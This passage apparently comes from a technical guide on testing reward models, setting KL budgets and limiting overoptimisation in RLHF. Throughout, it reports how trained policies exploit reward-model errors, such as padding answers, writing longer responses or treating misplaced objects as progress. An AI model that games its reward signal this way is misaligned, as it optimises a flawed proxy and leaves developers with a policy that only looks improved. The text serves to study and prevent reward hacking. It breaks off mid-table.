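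In robotics, where reward models judge from video whether a robot is doing its task, a model can be good at filtering attempts but poor at detecting setbacks within them. In a November 2026 survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues reviewed 114 methods and tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The tenth of attempts that one model, RoboReward, scored highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth would. But when a robot lost ground during a task, for example by dropping an object, RoboReward lowered its score only about 4% of the time.

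A developer could reasonably use RoboReward to choose which recordings to keep. Using it to reward a robot moment by moment would be much riskier, since the robot would almost never lose reward for undoing its own work. Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to be more faithful when it is under more *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard something searches for high scores. A fixed set of recordings contains only the mistakes that happened to occur, but a policy in training keeps moving toward whatever scores well, even if it doesn't accomplish the task. Several of the reward models treated putting an object in the wrong place as progress, so a policy trained with one of them could learn to misplace objects.

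Liang and colleagues tested selection and filtering on recordings and did not train policies themselves. They cite an experiment in which training against a fixed reward model increased both successes and mistakes with the wrong object. Malik and colleagues' results for language models fit the same pattern, because the scores that predicted selection well were of little use for predicting the results of PPO.

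### A test procedure

The six steps below are for a developer who plans to train a policy. Someone who only wants to select among responses needs only the first two steps and the best-of-16 check from the last. None of the studies establishes pass marks for these steps, so the numbers in them are starting points.

The test set should contain about 400 prompts of the kind the policy will train on, grouped by type and kept out of the reward model's training data. For each prompt, people whose judgement the reward model is meant to approximate should compare two existing responses. An accuracy of 70% on 400 comparisons is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, but comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more sensitive. If they disagree on 80 pairs and one is right on 50 of them, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 40 tries if the models were equally accurate.

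The test should also include a trivial rule for comparison, such as always preferring the longer response. Liang and colleagues found that a predictor that used only elapsed time got a perfect score on a common measure of robot progress, which a developer would not learn without trying it. A reward model isn't ready for training if it doesn't clearly beat the trivial rule, or if it is close to chance on any type of prompt that matters. If the raters barely agree with each other on some type of prompt, the test can't show whether the reward model is good enough there, and the question the raters were asked needs to be reviewed first.

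**2. Testing on the policy's own responses.** This test samples 16 responses to each prompt from the policy to be trained and has people compare pairs of them. Wen and colleagues found mixed evidence for it. Switching to the policy's own responses raised the test's correlation with PPO results only from 0.61 to 0.65, and lowered its correlation with best-of-n results from 0.75 to 0.64. But Razin and colleagues found that reward hacking was worst when reward models were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own, so the test is worth doing before training.

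The test set should include many pairs in which both responses are decent and one is excellent. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on pairs like these predicted PPO results best, probably because a policy in training soon stops giving its worst responses. If accuracy was good in the first step but is close to chance on these pairs, that is a reason to stop, because the reward model may be recognising which language model wrote a response instead of how good it is. The obvious data to add is then comparisons between the policy's own responses.

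**3. Spread of scores.** The tester scores all 16 responses to each prompt and calculates the standard deviation, then rewords some of the responses without changing their content and measures how far their scores move. This needs raters only for a quick check that the rewording preserved the content. *Training should not go ahead if, on most prompts, the scores of different responses vary no more than the scores of the same response reworded*, because the policy would be learning mainly from noise.

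**4. Calculate harm-aware accuracy.** This requires no new data, because the average of the 16 scores gives V. The measure predicts training results only weakly, so use it to break ties between candidates and to decide which errors to read. It counts only errors in which a bad response scores above average, since training may make such responses more common. *Stop if many of these errors share a feature that the policy could easily produce more often*, such as a confident summary. Read the excluded errors too, in case the reward model is giving excellent responses below-average scores.

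**5. Check the reasons.** Zhang and colleagues used a method that works even for reward models that output only a number. They took responses about a culture and changed the central fact in some versions, while in others they changed only the phrasing, the language or an explicit mention of the culture. The best reward models reacted strongly to the changed fact and little to the rest, and weaker ones did the reverse. A developer can do the same with about 100 responses by introducing one real error into each and, separately, improving its layout. For a generative reward model, the Fidelity Score is a further check. *Stop if cosmetic changes move the score as much as real errors do.*

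**6. People judge a short pilot.** Before any training, people compare the highest-scoring of the 16 responses with one chosen at random, without knowing which is which. If they don't prefer the highest-scoring one, there is no point in training a policy to write more like it. It also helps to check whether the reward model's choices get worse as it chooses from more responses, as Frick and colleagues saw with many reward models on a coding test.

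The next step is to train the policy briefly, save several versions, and have people compare each one blind with the starting policy. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes about 400 votes, and in Frick and colleagues' experiment the best policy beat its starting point by only about that margin. *Training should stop if the proxy reward has clearly risen but people don't prefer the new policy, or if they prefer an earlier version to a later one.* A lack of preference very early on is less conclusive, so it is worth reading some of the responses before giving up, in case the best ones are becoming more common.

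A successful pilot doesn't prove that the reward model is sound, because the policy can improve while the reward model becomes less accurate on the policy's new responses. This is one reason to treat the fidelity of feedback as something to evaluate separately from the ability of the policy, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does. Repeating the second step with responses from the pilot policy takes a few hundred more comparisons and gives an early warning of this loss of accuracy.

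If several reward models pass every step, their differences may not matter much, as in Malik and colleagues' experiment, where PPO results levelled off. A reasonable choice is then one that started from the same model as the policy, or the one that needs the least compute to run.

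## Deciding how hard to optimise against a reward model

A reward model that is accurate on average can still mislead a policy, because optimisation favours high scores, which include a disproportionate share of the reward model's overestimates. The harder a developer optimises, the larger that share can become.

In an example from Gao and colleagues, a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a small proxy reward model picked the best answer from larger and larger samples.

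| Answers to choose from | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten answers to choose from, the reward model picked the right one. It was just as accurate with a hundred, but the larger sample happened to include an answer that it badly overrated. (The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.) Results for a single prompt are erratic, but the average over many prompts rises smoothly and then falls as the number of answers grows.

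### How selection collects errors

Suppose half of a policy's answers are right and half are wrong, and the scores in each group are normally distributed. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A right answer then outscores a wrong one 71% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models.

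The share of answers that are right falls from 66% among those scoring above 1 to half among those scoring above 3 and 7% among those scoring above 5. This reward model is useful for picking the best of four answers, but the highest-scoring answer out of 10,000 would usually be wrong.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) suggests that real reward models can behave like this. In its experiments, reward models scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the averages and variances suggested that wrong responses may dominate the highest scores.

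A policy can also learn to produce more of the responses that the reward model overrates. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that the policy then drifts toward responses that were rare in the reward model's training data and whose scores are least reliable.

### What a KL penalty does to an error

The KL penalty limits this drift, and the best policy under the penalty shows how much protection it gives. For one prompt, the training objective is

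J(π) = sum of π(y) · r(y) − β · sum of π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

over all responses y. The formula for the best policy, given earlier without proof, reweights the starting policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z, where Z = sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

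Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when the policy is π*.

For two responses a and b, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If the reward model overstates the gap between a and b by e, the error multiplies the odds of a over b by exp(e/β). With β = 0.1 and e = 0.3, the factor is exp(3), or about 20.

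Suppose a policy pads 5% of its answers, and the reward model scores padded answers 0.3 higher than the others, although they are equally good. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty pads 51% of its answers. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 multiplies the odds of padding by exp(15), or about 3.3 million, so nearly every answer is padded. Real training usually stops well before this optimum, which is presumably one reason such small penalties work.

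*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) derives a related limit on how rare the ideal policy's responses can become in a policy trained on the wrong reward. This limit also grows exponentially with the reward error divided by β, where the error is measured after subtracting the constant that makes it smallest.

The example also shows that a serious failure can require only a small KL divergence. Raising the share of padded answers from 5% to 51% gives a divergence of only 0.87 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and padding every answer gives log 20, or about 3 nats. A KL penalty therefore restrains rare kinds of response much more than faults the policy already shows fairly often.

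### Where gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues produced the standard picture of overoptimisation in an experiment where a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for the human. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy reward model in two ways: choosing the best of n responses, and training with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They then plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.

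Choosing the best of n responses changes the distribution of answers without any training, and its KL divergence is usually calculated as

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

This is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The gold reward gained over the starting policy closely followed two formulas:

best of n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

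The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how much early optimisation raises the gold reward, and b measures how quickly errors reduce that gain. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak.

| Method | Distance d at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the whole gain has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | a / (2b) | a² / (4b) | a / b |
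| Reinforcement learning | exp(a/b − 1) | b · exp(a/b − 1) | exp(a/b) |

KL divergence is the square of d. Under these formulas, the gain from best-of-n selection falls to zero at 4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, and for reinforcement learning a stayed about the same, so gold reward peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

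At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold reward, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. If this holds generally, the penalty is a convenient way to limit optimisation, but it doesn't produce better responses than stopping early at the same KL divergence.

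*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

### How much optimisation the data can support

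Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised gold reward, but no clean formula described by how much. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the policy has M comparisons to learn from. If its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K, then

average gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

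Here p is the probability that any given response is relevant to any given prompt. It represents how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others, so it is tiny if each prompt needs its own comparisons and larger if a lesson from one prompt applies to many.

The proof derives two upper bounds, one of which comes from the KL budget. The starting policy chooses responses without knowing their rewards, so its rewards are normally distributed around the average, with standard deviation σ. By a standard inequality, moving the policy by K nats raises the average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

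The comparison data also limit how much a policy can gain from optimisation. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average. If a fraction p of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt, there are about 2pM to choose from. Even with their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than the best of them. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m = 2pM responses exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log m).

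Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to the limit. They rank √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, then choose the highest-ranked ones that the KL budget allows. For large K and M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit, even with noisy comparisons.

With p = 0.001, the data ceiling grows slowly:

| Comparisons | Highest possible average gain | KL divergence at which the data become the limit |
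|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 3.6σ | 6.4 nats |
| 3 million | 4.2σ | 8.7 nats |
| 30 million | 4.7σ | 11.0 nats |

Ten times as many comparisons support only another 2.3 nats of optimisation. Only the product of p and M matters, so making comparisons ten times more relevant to the policy's prompts would have the same effect as collecting ten times as many. This favours spending on well-chosen prompts over collecting more comparisons.

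The theorem describes a ceiling and doesn't by itself explain why gold reward falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, so it gives an average score to any response the data provides no information about. Optimising such an estimate never lowers gold reward on average. A real reward model can give unfamiliar responses very high scores, and a policy optimised against it can then get worse.

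To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model judge 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest average gold reward its picks reached.

For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The formula still fitted well when noise flipped a third of the labels. It also fitted when the exp(r/β) reweighting derived above replaced best-of-n selection.

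This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply in this setting, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0%), though the square root did better with the larger proxies. The researchers added data by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset covered only two. Their results therefore don't separate the effect of having more comparisons from the effect of having more varied ones. For each proxy, they picked the amount of optimisation that gave the highest gold reward, which a developer can't do without a gold score. They also didn't train a policy or involve people.

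### Low average error is not enough

Developers often estimate a reward model's error on responses from the starting policy, because those are the responses they have. A small error there doesn't guarantee that optimisation will work. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) relates this error to *regret*, which here means how much less gold reward the chosen responses get than those of a better policy.

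The loss depends on *coverage*, C, which is the average of π_better(y) / π₀(y) over the better policy's responses. If the best response starts with a probability of 1% and the better policy always gives it, C is 100. For any method of choosing responses, Huang and colleagues prove that there are cases where

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · mean squared error of the reward model)

If C is 100 and the typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss can be 0.25. More computation or a better algorithm can't remove this worst case, because the scores don't contain enough information.

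Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on 1 in 10,000 responses, which are worthless but get the top score of 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001. If we pick the highest-scoring of 16 responses, we get a bad one about 0.16% of the time, but if we pick from 10,000, we get a bad one about 63% of the time. A policy trained to a KL divergence of 1 nat from the original policy could give bad responses about 16% of the time, and at 9.2 nats it could give only bad responses.

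These results establish that the decline can happen, but not how often. Huang and colleagues observed it with a real reward model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As the reward model chose from more answers, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the chosen answer's score kept rising.

Less aggressive selection helps. *Soft* best-of-n picks a response at random, favouring higher scores, instead of always picking the top one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) found that this reduced overoptimisation when the reward model was weak. Huang and colleagues' method limits how much selection can raise a rare response's probability. On the maths problems, its accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

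### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example with 1 in 10,000 bad responses, no score could be wrong by more than 1 point. If errors have no such limit, a KL penalty may give no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for *heavy-tailed* scores, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The result does not cover normally distributed scores, which are light-tailed.

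If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy meets both. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy but very occasionally gives a response with an enormous score.

Suppose the original policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1, so one in a trillion scores above 10,000. A new policy that gives such a high-scoring response once in 1,000 answers, and otherwise answers as before, raises the average score by more than 10 points with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.02 nats. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations. If the extreme scores are errors, the new policy's answers are no better than the original's.

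The formula for the best penalised policy does not apply in this case, because Z is infinite for every value of β. Selecting only responses that score above a very high threshold also fails if the errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed enough, because those responses are then no better on average than responses chosen at random.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

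They then checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens did too, but the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers also used an attack algorithm to search for high-scoring strings. A policy that gave the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy, and its average score would be only about 0.02 points higher.

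Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to be the usual problem, though two reward models from 2024 are a small sample and no search can rule out a few strings with extreme rewards. Even if the tails are heavy, Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed KL penalty probably won't find the policies in their proof. They are less optimistic about training that caps KL divergence at a fixed value.

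Independence is much less realistic. If a reward model wrongly rewards padding, its errors fall on padded answers, which the padding may also make worse than average. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. They also give an example in which extreme selection gains nothing, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Only mediocre responses get noisy scores in this example, so they receive all the highest scores.

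A developer can rule out the extreme case by limiting the scores. This does little harm when the scores are only a rough guide to quality, but it can be harmful when extreme scores reflect real gains or losses. If a trading system's rewards are limited, for instance, it is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for any other loss beyond the limit.

Another option is to replace KL divergence with a measure that penalises large probability ratios more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which for order 2 is

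D₂(π ‖ π₀) = log(average of π(y) / π₀(y) over the new policy's responses)

In the example with the one-in-a-trillion scores, KL divergence is 0.02 nats but D₂ is about 14. Best-of-n selection has similar protection because it can't make any response more than n times as likely. In experiments with heavy-tailed scores and with attacks on the reward model, the Rényi penalty brought proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. The researchers created the heavy tails on purpose, so we can't infer much from the results about how much ordinary training would benefit.

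### What a larger reward model buys

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same kind of data, about 82,000 comparisons. On RewardBench, the smallest scored 92.0 and the largest 95.2. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against each reward model.

The policies differed more than we would expect from those scores. The policy trained with the 7B reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, and much of its apparent improvement on Arena-Hard (a chat benchmark) disappeared after an adjustment for style. The policy trained with the 72B reward model had much more stable response lengths, got the best style-adjusted result, and was about 3 points more accurate on a maths test.

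Training against the 7B reward model also collapsed early. Wang and colleagues delayed the collapse by changing how they averaged the training loss and by keeping each reward between −1 and 1.

| Training against the 7B reward model | Step of the best version before collapse | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty of 0.001 | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Same penalty, loss averaged within each response first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
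| Same again, with limited rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

All three runs had the same KL penalty, so it can't account for the difference between them. Limiting the rewards allowed another 400 steps and raised the ordinary score, but the style-adjusted score fell slightly. Some of the later training may have improved style more than substance.

The 72B reward model needed none of these precautions. When the researchers removed the KL penalty and the reward limits in a test with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the Arena-Hard score rose from 90.0 to 91.0 and the style-adjusted score from 89.1 to 89.4. But they still protected the reward model by using only prompts from its training data and leaving out maths and competitive programming. Unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable.

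*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied story writing with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. At each step, the policy wrote two stories, a judge chose one, and a DPO update made the chosen story more likely. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

Larger judges helped even when they were already bigger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy with verdict-only judges, going from a 4B judge to a 14B one raised the policy's gold rating from 1467 to 1630 Elo. On the usual Elo scale, a policy with that lead wins about 72% of comparisons. But among reasoning judges, the 14B one did slightly worse than the 8B one.

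Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set, but policies trained with them were usually worse. Policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Between the peak and the end of training, policies lost an average of 60 points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. Training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%.

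*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite with 1.7-billion-parameter judges. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges improved faster at first, but their gold scores then fell very low. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak and then declined by less.

The choice of gold judge may explain the disagreement. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gave only verdicts, while the other study used gpt-oss-120b, which reasons. In each study, the proxies that worked the same way as the gold judge did better. The studies also trained their judges differently, so this explanation is only a possibility.

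There are other reasons to doubt the gold ratings for stories. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare the best policies from two of the settings, it chose the ones trained with verdict-only judges in just 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated verdict-only policy began with the same line. People would probably notice this repetition sooner than the gold judge did. The evidence supports using a larger reward model, but not choosing one based on whether it reasons.

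### Setting a KL budget

A KL budget is the distance a policy may move before someone checks whether it has improved. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a faulty reward model without correcting it. Some recent training runs succeed without a KL penalty, but developers should still record KL divergence because it shows how far the policy has moved from the responses they tested the reward model on.

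KL budgets from other projects don't transfer well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of Pythia without a KL penalty, and the 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimised severely at KL divergences that didn't immediately harm the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter ones. Budgets can also be in different units, per token or per answer. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token answer.

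The coefficient β transfers even less well, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. It is therefore better to choose a target KL divergence and adjust β during training to stay near it, as developers often do.

With little extra work, the pilot's best-of-16 check can give a first estimate of how hard to optimise, if people also compare a randomly chosen response with the best of 4, 64 and 256. Suppose their preference for the selected response grows up to n = 64 and then shrinks. The KL divergence for the best of 64 is 3.2 nats, but this is not a suitable budget for reinforcement learning, which used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The two methods were more alike in how gold scores related to proxy scores, so a better time for the first check is when the policy's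 average proxy score reaches that of the best of 64.

After that, people can compare the starting policy with versions saved at KL divergences such as 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats, which are evenly spaced in d. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding adversarial prompts and safety tests to such human judgements.

Two versions of the policy are enough for a rough estimate of the peak. Suppose people's preference for the policy is 10 percentage points above an even split at 4 nats and 12 points above it at 16 nats. The values of d are 2 and 4, so gain divided by d is 5 and then 3. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, this ratio equals a − b · log d, which gives b = 2.9 and a = 7. The peak is then at d = exp(a/b − 1) = 4.2, or about 17 nats, so the second version is close to the best.

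With 400 votes per version, each win rate is uncertain by about 5 points, so this estimate could be far off. But the peak is fairly flat, so the budget only has to be roughly right. According to the same formula, stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses about 5% of the possible gain, stopping at double loses about 8%, and stopping at four times loses 39%. It is therefore safer to set the budget slightly too low than slightly too high.

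A reasonable stopping rule is to end training when proxy reward is still rising but people have failed to prefer the newer version in two consecutive checks. A single failed check could be chance, unless people clearly prefer the older version. After stopping, the developer goes back to the version people liked best, which may not be the last one before the decline became obvious.

Automatic alarms can cover the time between checks. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a rule that stops a run if KL divergence grows by more than a set proportion at each of several consecutive steps, or if training reward falls too fast. The rule is meant to discard bad training settings, and it would miss a policy that slowly exploits the reward model while its reward rises. An alarm for growing response length would have caught the problem with Nemotron's 7B reward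 model.

A budget can also be too small. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1122. If people still clearly prefer the newest version when the policy reaches its limit, the developer should raise the limit and schedule another check. Loosening the penalty gradually may help. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lowering β in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, and periodically resetting the reference policy to the current one worked better still. Each reset returns the measured KL divergence to zero, so developers should also track the distance from the original policy.

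The team needs a new estimate whenever it changes the reward model or the policy. If it retrains the reward model on ten times as many comparisons, it can use Aouad and colleagues' formula to raise the budget by about 2.3 nats as a first guess, then check again. Once people's preference for the policy's responses has peaked, a larger budget makes the policy worse. Improving the policy further then requires a better reward model or fresh comparisons of its current responses.

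## Keeping the reward model reliable while the policy changes

A reward model learns from responses that people have compared. Each policy update makes some of those responses rarer and makes responses that nobody has compared more common. After enough updates, the reward model mostly scores text unlike its training data, so the accuracy measured before policy training no longer applies.

Suppose a reward model is right about 75% of comparisons between plainly written answers, but only 40% of those in which one answer ends with a confident summary. If such summaries appear in 5% of comparisons, its overall accuracy is 73%. If training the policy raises their share to 60%, the same reward model's accuracy falls to 54%.

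In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained small policies to summarise Reddit posts. They found that the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses fell toward chance (50%) as the policy moved away from its starting point.

A reward model can also become less useful without making more mistakes. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed scorers gave later responses increasingly similar scores, which left the policy less to learn from. Developers can respond to these problems by updating the reward model to account for the new responses or by relying on it less.

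### Collecting new judgements and retraining

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model on their choices and resume policy training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between them in place of a human. A new 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on these choices, and the policy was trained against it for 6,000 steps.

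In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the accumulated comparisons: training the reward model on all of them, on the newest 1,000, or on 1,000 drawn from every round. Training on all of them worked best. But the model trained only on the newest 1,000 also did much better than the first round's reward model, which had just as much data, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same.

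The advantage of keeping all the data may be smaller in real projects. Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so 1,000 may have been too few. A team that already has 100,000 comparisons would probably gain less from adding old data to new. Keeping everything also makes reward-model training longer. Over four rounds of 1,000 new comparisons each, the reward models process 10,000 comparisons instead of 4,000.

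The policy's starting point in each round mattered too. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards the previous round's optimisation. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its responses had lost much of their variety, so the better reward model had little to select from. Starting partway between the previous round's starting policy and its trained policy gave steady improvement, but it didn't recover the runs that had gone badly wrong.

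A retrained reward model also becomes outdated. In every round, the proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved beyond the responses in the new comparisons. It therefore makes sense to schedule new comparisons according to how far the policy has moved rather than at fixed intervals.

Reweighting old comparisons takes less work than collecting new ones. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives more weight to comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to produce. Reweighting can't help with a kind of response that nobody has compared.

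### Giving the reward model the policy's internal states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step without new human judgements. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the policy computes internally as it processes a response.

An ordinary reward model condenses the prompt and response into one list of numbers, e, from which a small scoring component calculates the score. R2M adds an attention layer that uses e to select relevant information from the policy's hidden states and produces a second list, ê. The scoring component then receives

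ω · e + (1 − ω) · ê

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls during training, so the policy's states gradually have more influence. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the reward model's attention layer and scoring component, which limits the computation needed. For each prompt, it treats the response with the highest reward-model score as preferred to the one with the lowest. An additional loss term pushes the scores within each group apart.

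With Llama-3-8B as the policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Retraining only the scoring component, without the hidden states, raised it to 31.0%, so both parts of the method seem to contribute. Adding the hidden states without training the new layer lowered the win rate to 24.4%, about the same as adding random noise. On summaries written by Pythia-2.8B, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

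Retraining a reward model on preferences derived from its own scores can reinforce its errors. If it overrates padding, the padded response will tend to be labelled as preferred, and retraining will strengthen that bias. Random errors in the scores may cancel out on average, as Huang and colleagues argue, but a consistent bias towards padding does not.

Some evidence suggests that R2M does more than reinforce its existing judgements. Its accuracy on a separate test set rose from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy. But the responses in that test set were fixed, so the gain is weak evidence of accuracy on what the policy writes late in training. R2M also ties the reward model to one policy and lets that policy raise its score through its internal states as well as its text.

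### Combining reward models and preparing for the worst

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust scores on which the models disagree. They can average the scores, subtract a penalty for disagreement or use the lowest score. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies exploited irrelevant features that every model in an ensemble rewarded.

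In their own experiments, an ensemble with a disagreement penalty did worse than a single reward model in all four summarisation settings but better in both settings with general instructions. To keep the comparison fair, the ensemble's three models were each smaller than the single model. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using only the latest one, although ensembles of larger models did better.

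A developer can also plan for errors with a single reward model. Suppose the scores of all responses to a prompt could be wrong by a total of δ points. The usual robust method maximises the average reward in the worst case, which is

average proxy reward − δ · (probability of the policy's most common response)

because the worst case takes all δ points from that response. The policy can protect itself only by spreading its probability over more responses.

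*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead minimises the worst-case regret, measured against the best policy for the true rewards. The worst case is now that one response is δ points better than its score, so the method maximises

average proxy reward − largest value of (r_i − δ · π_i) over all responses i

where r_i is a response's proxy score and π_i its probability.

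Suppose three responses score 1, 0.3 and 0, and δ is 1. Maximising the worst-case reward gives the first two responses 50% probability each, despite the large difference in their scores. Minimising the worst-case regret gives them 85% and 15%. Both methods hedge, but the regret method makes more use of what the reward model has learned.

In training, the method adds a bonus to sampled responses, with δ setting its size. It increases δ as the policy moves away from its starting point, since the scores are probably less reliable there. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the highest gold reward was

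| Method | Highest gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
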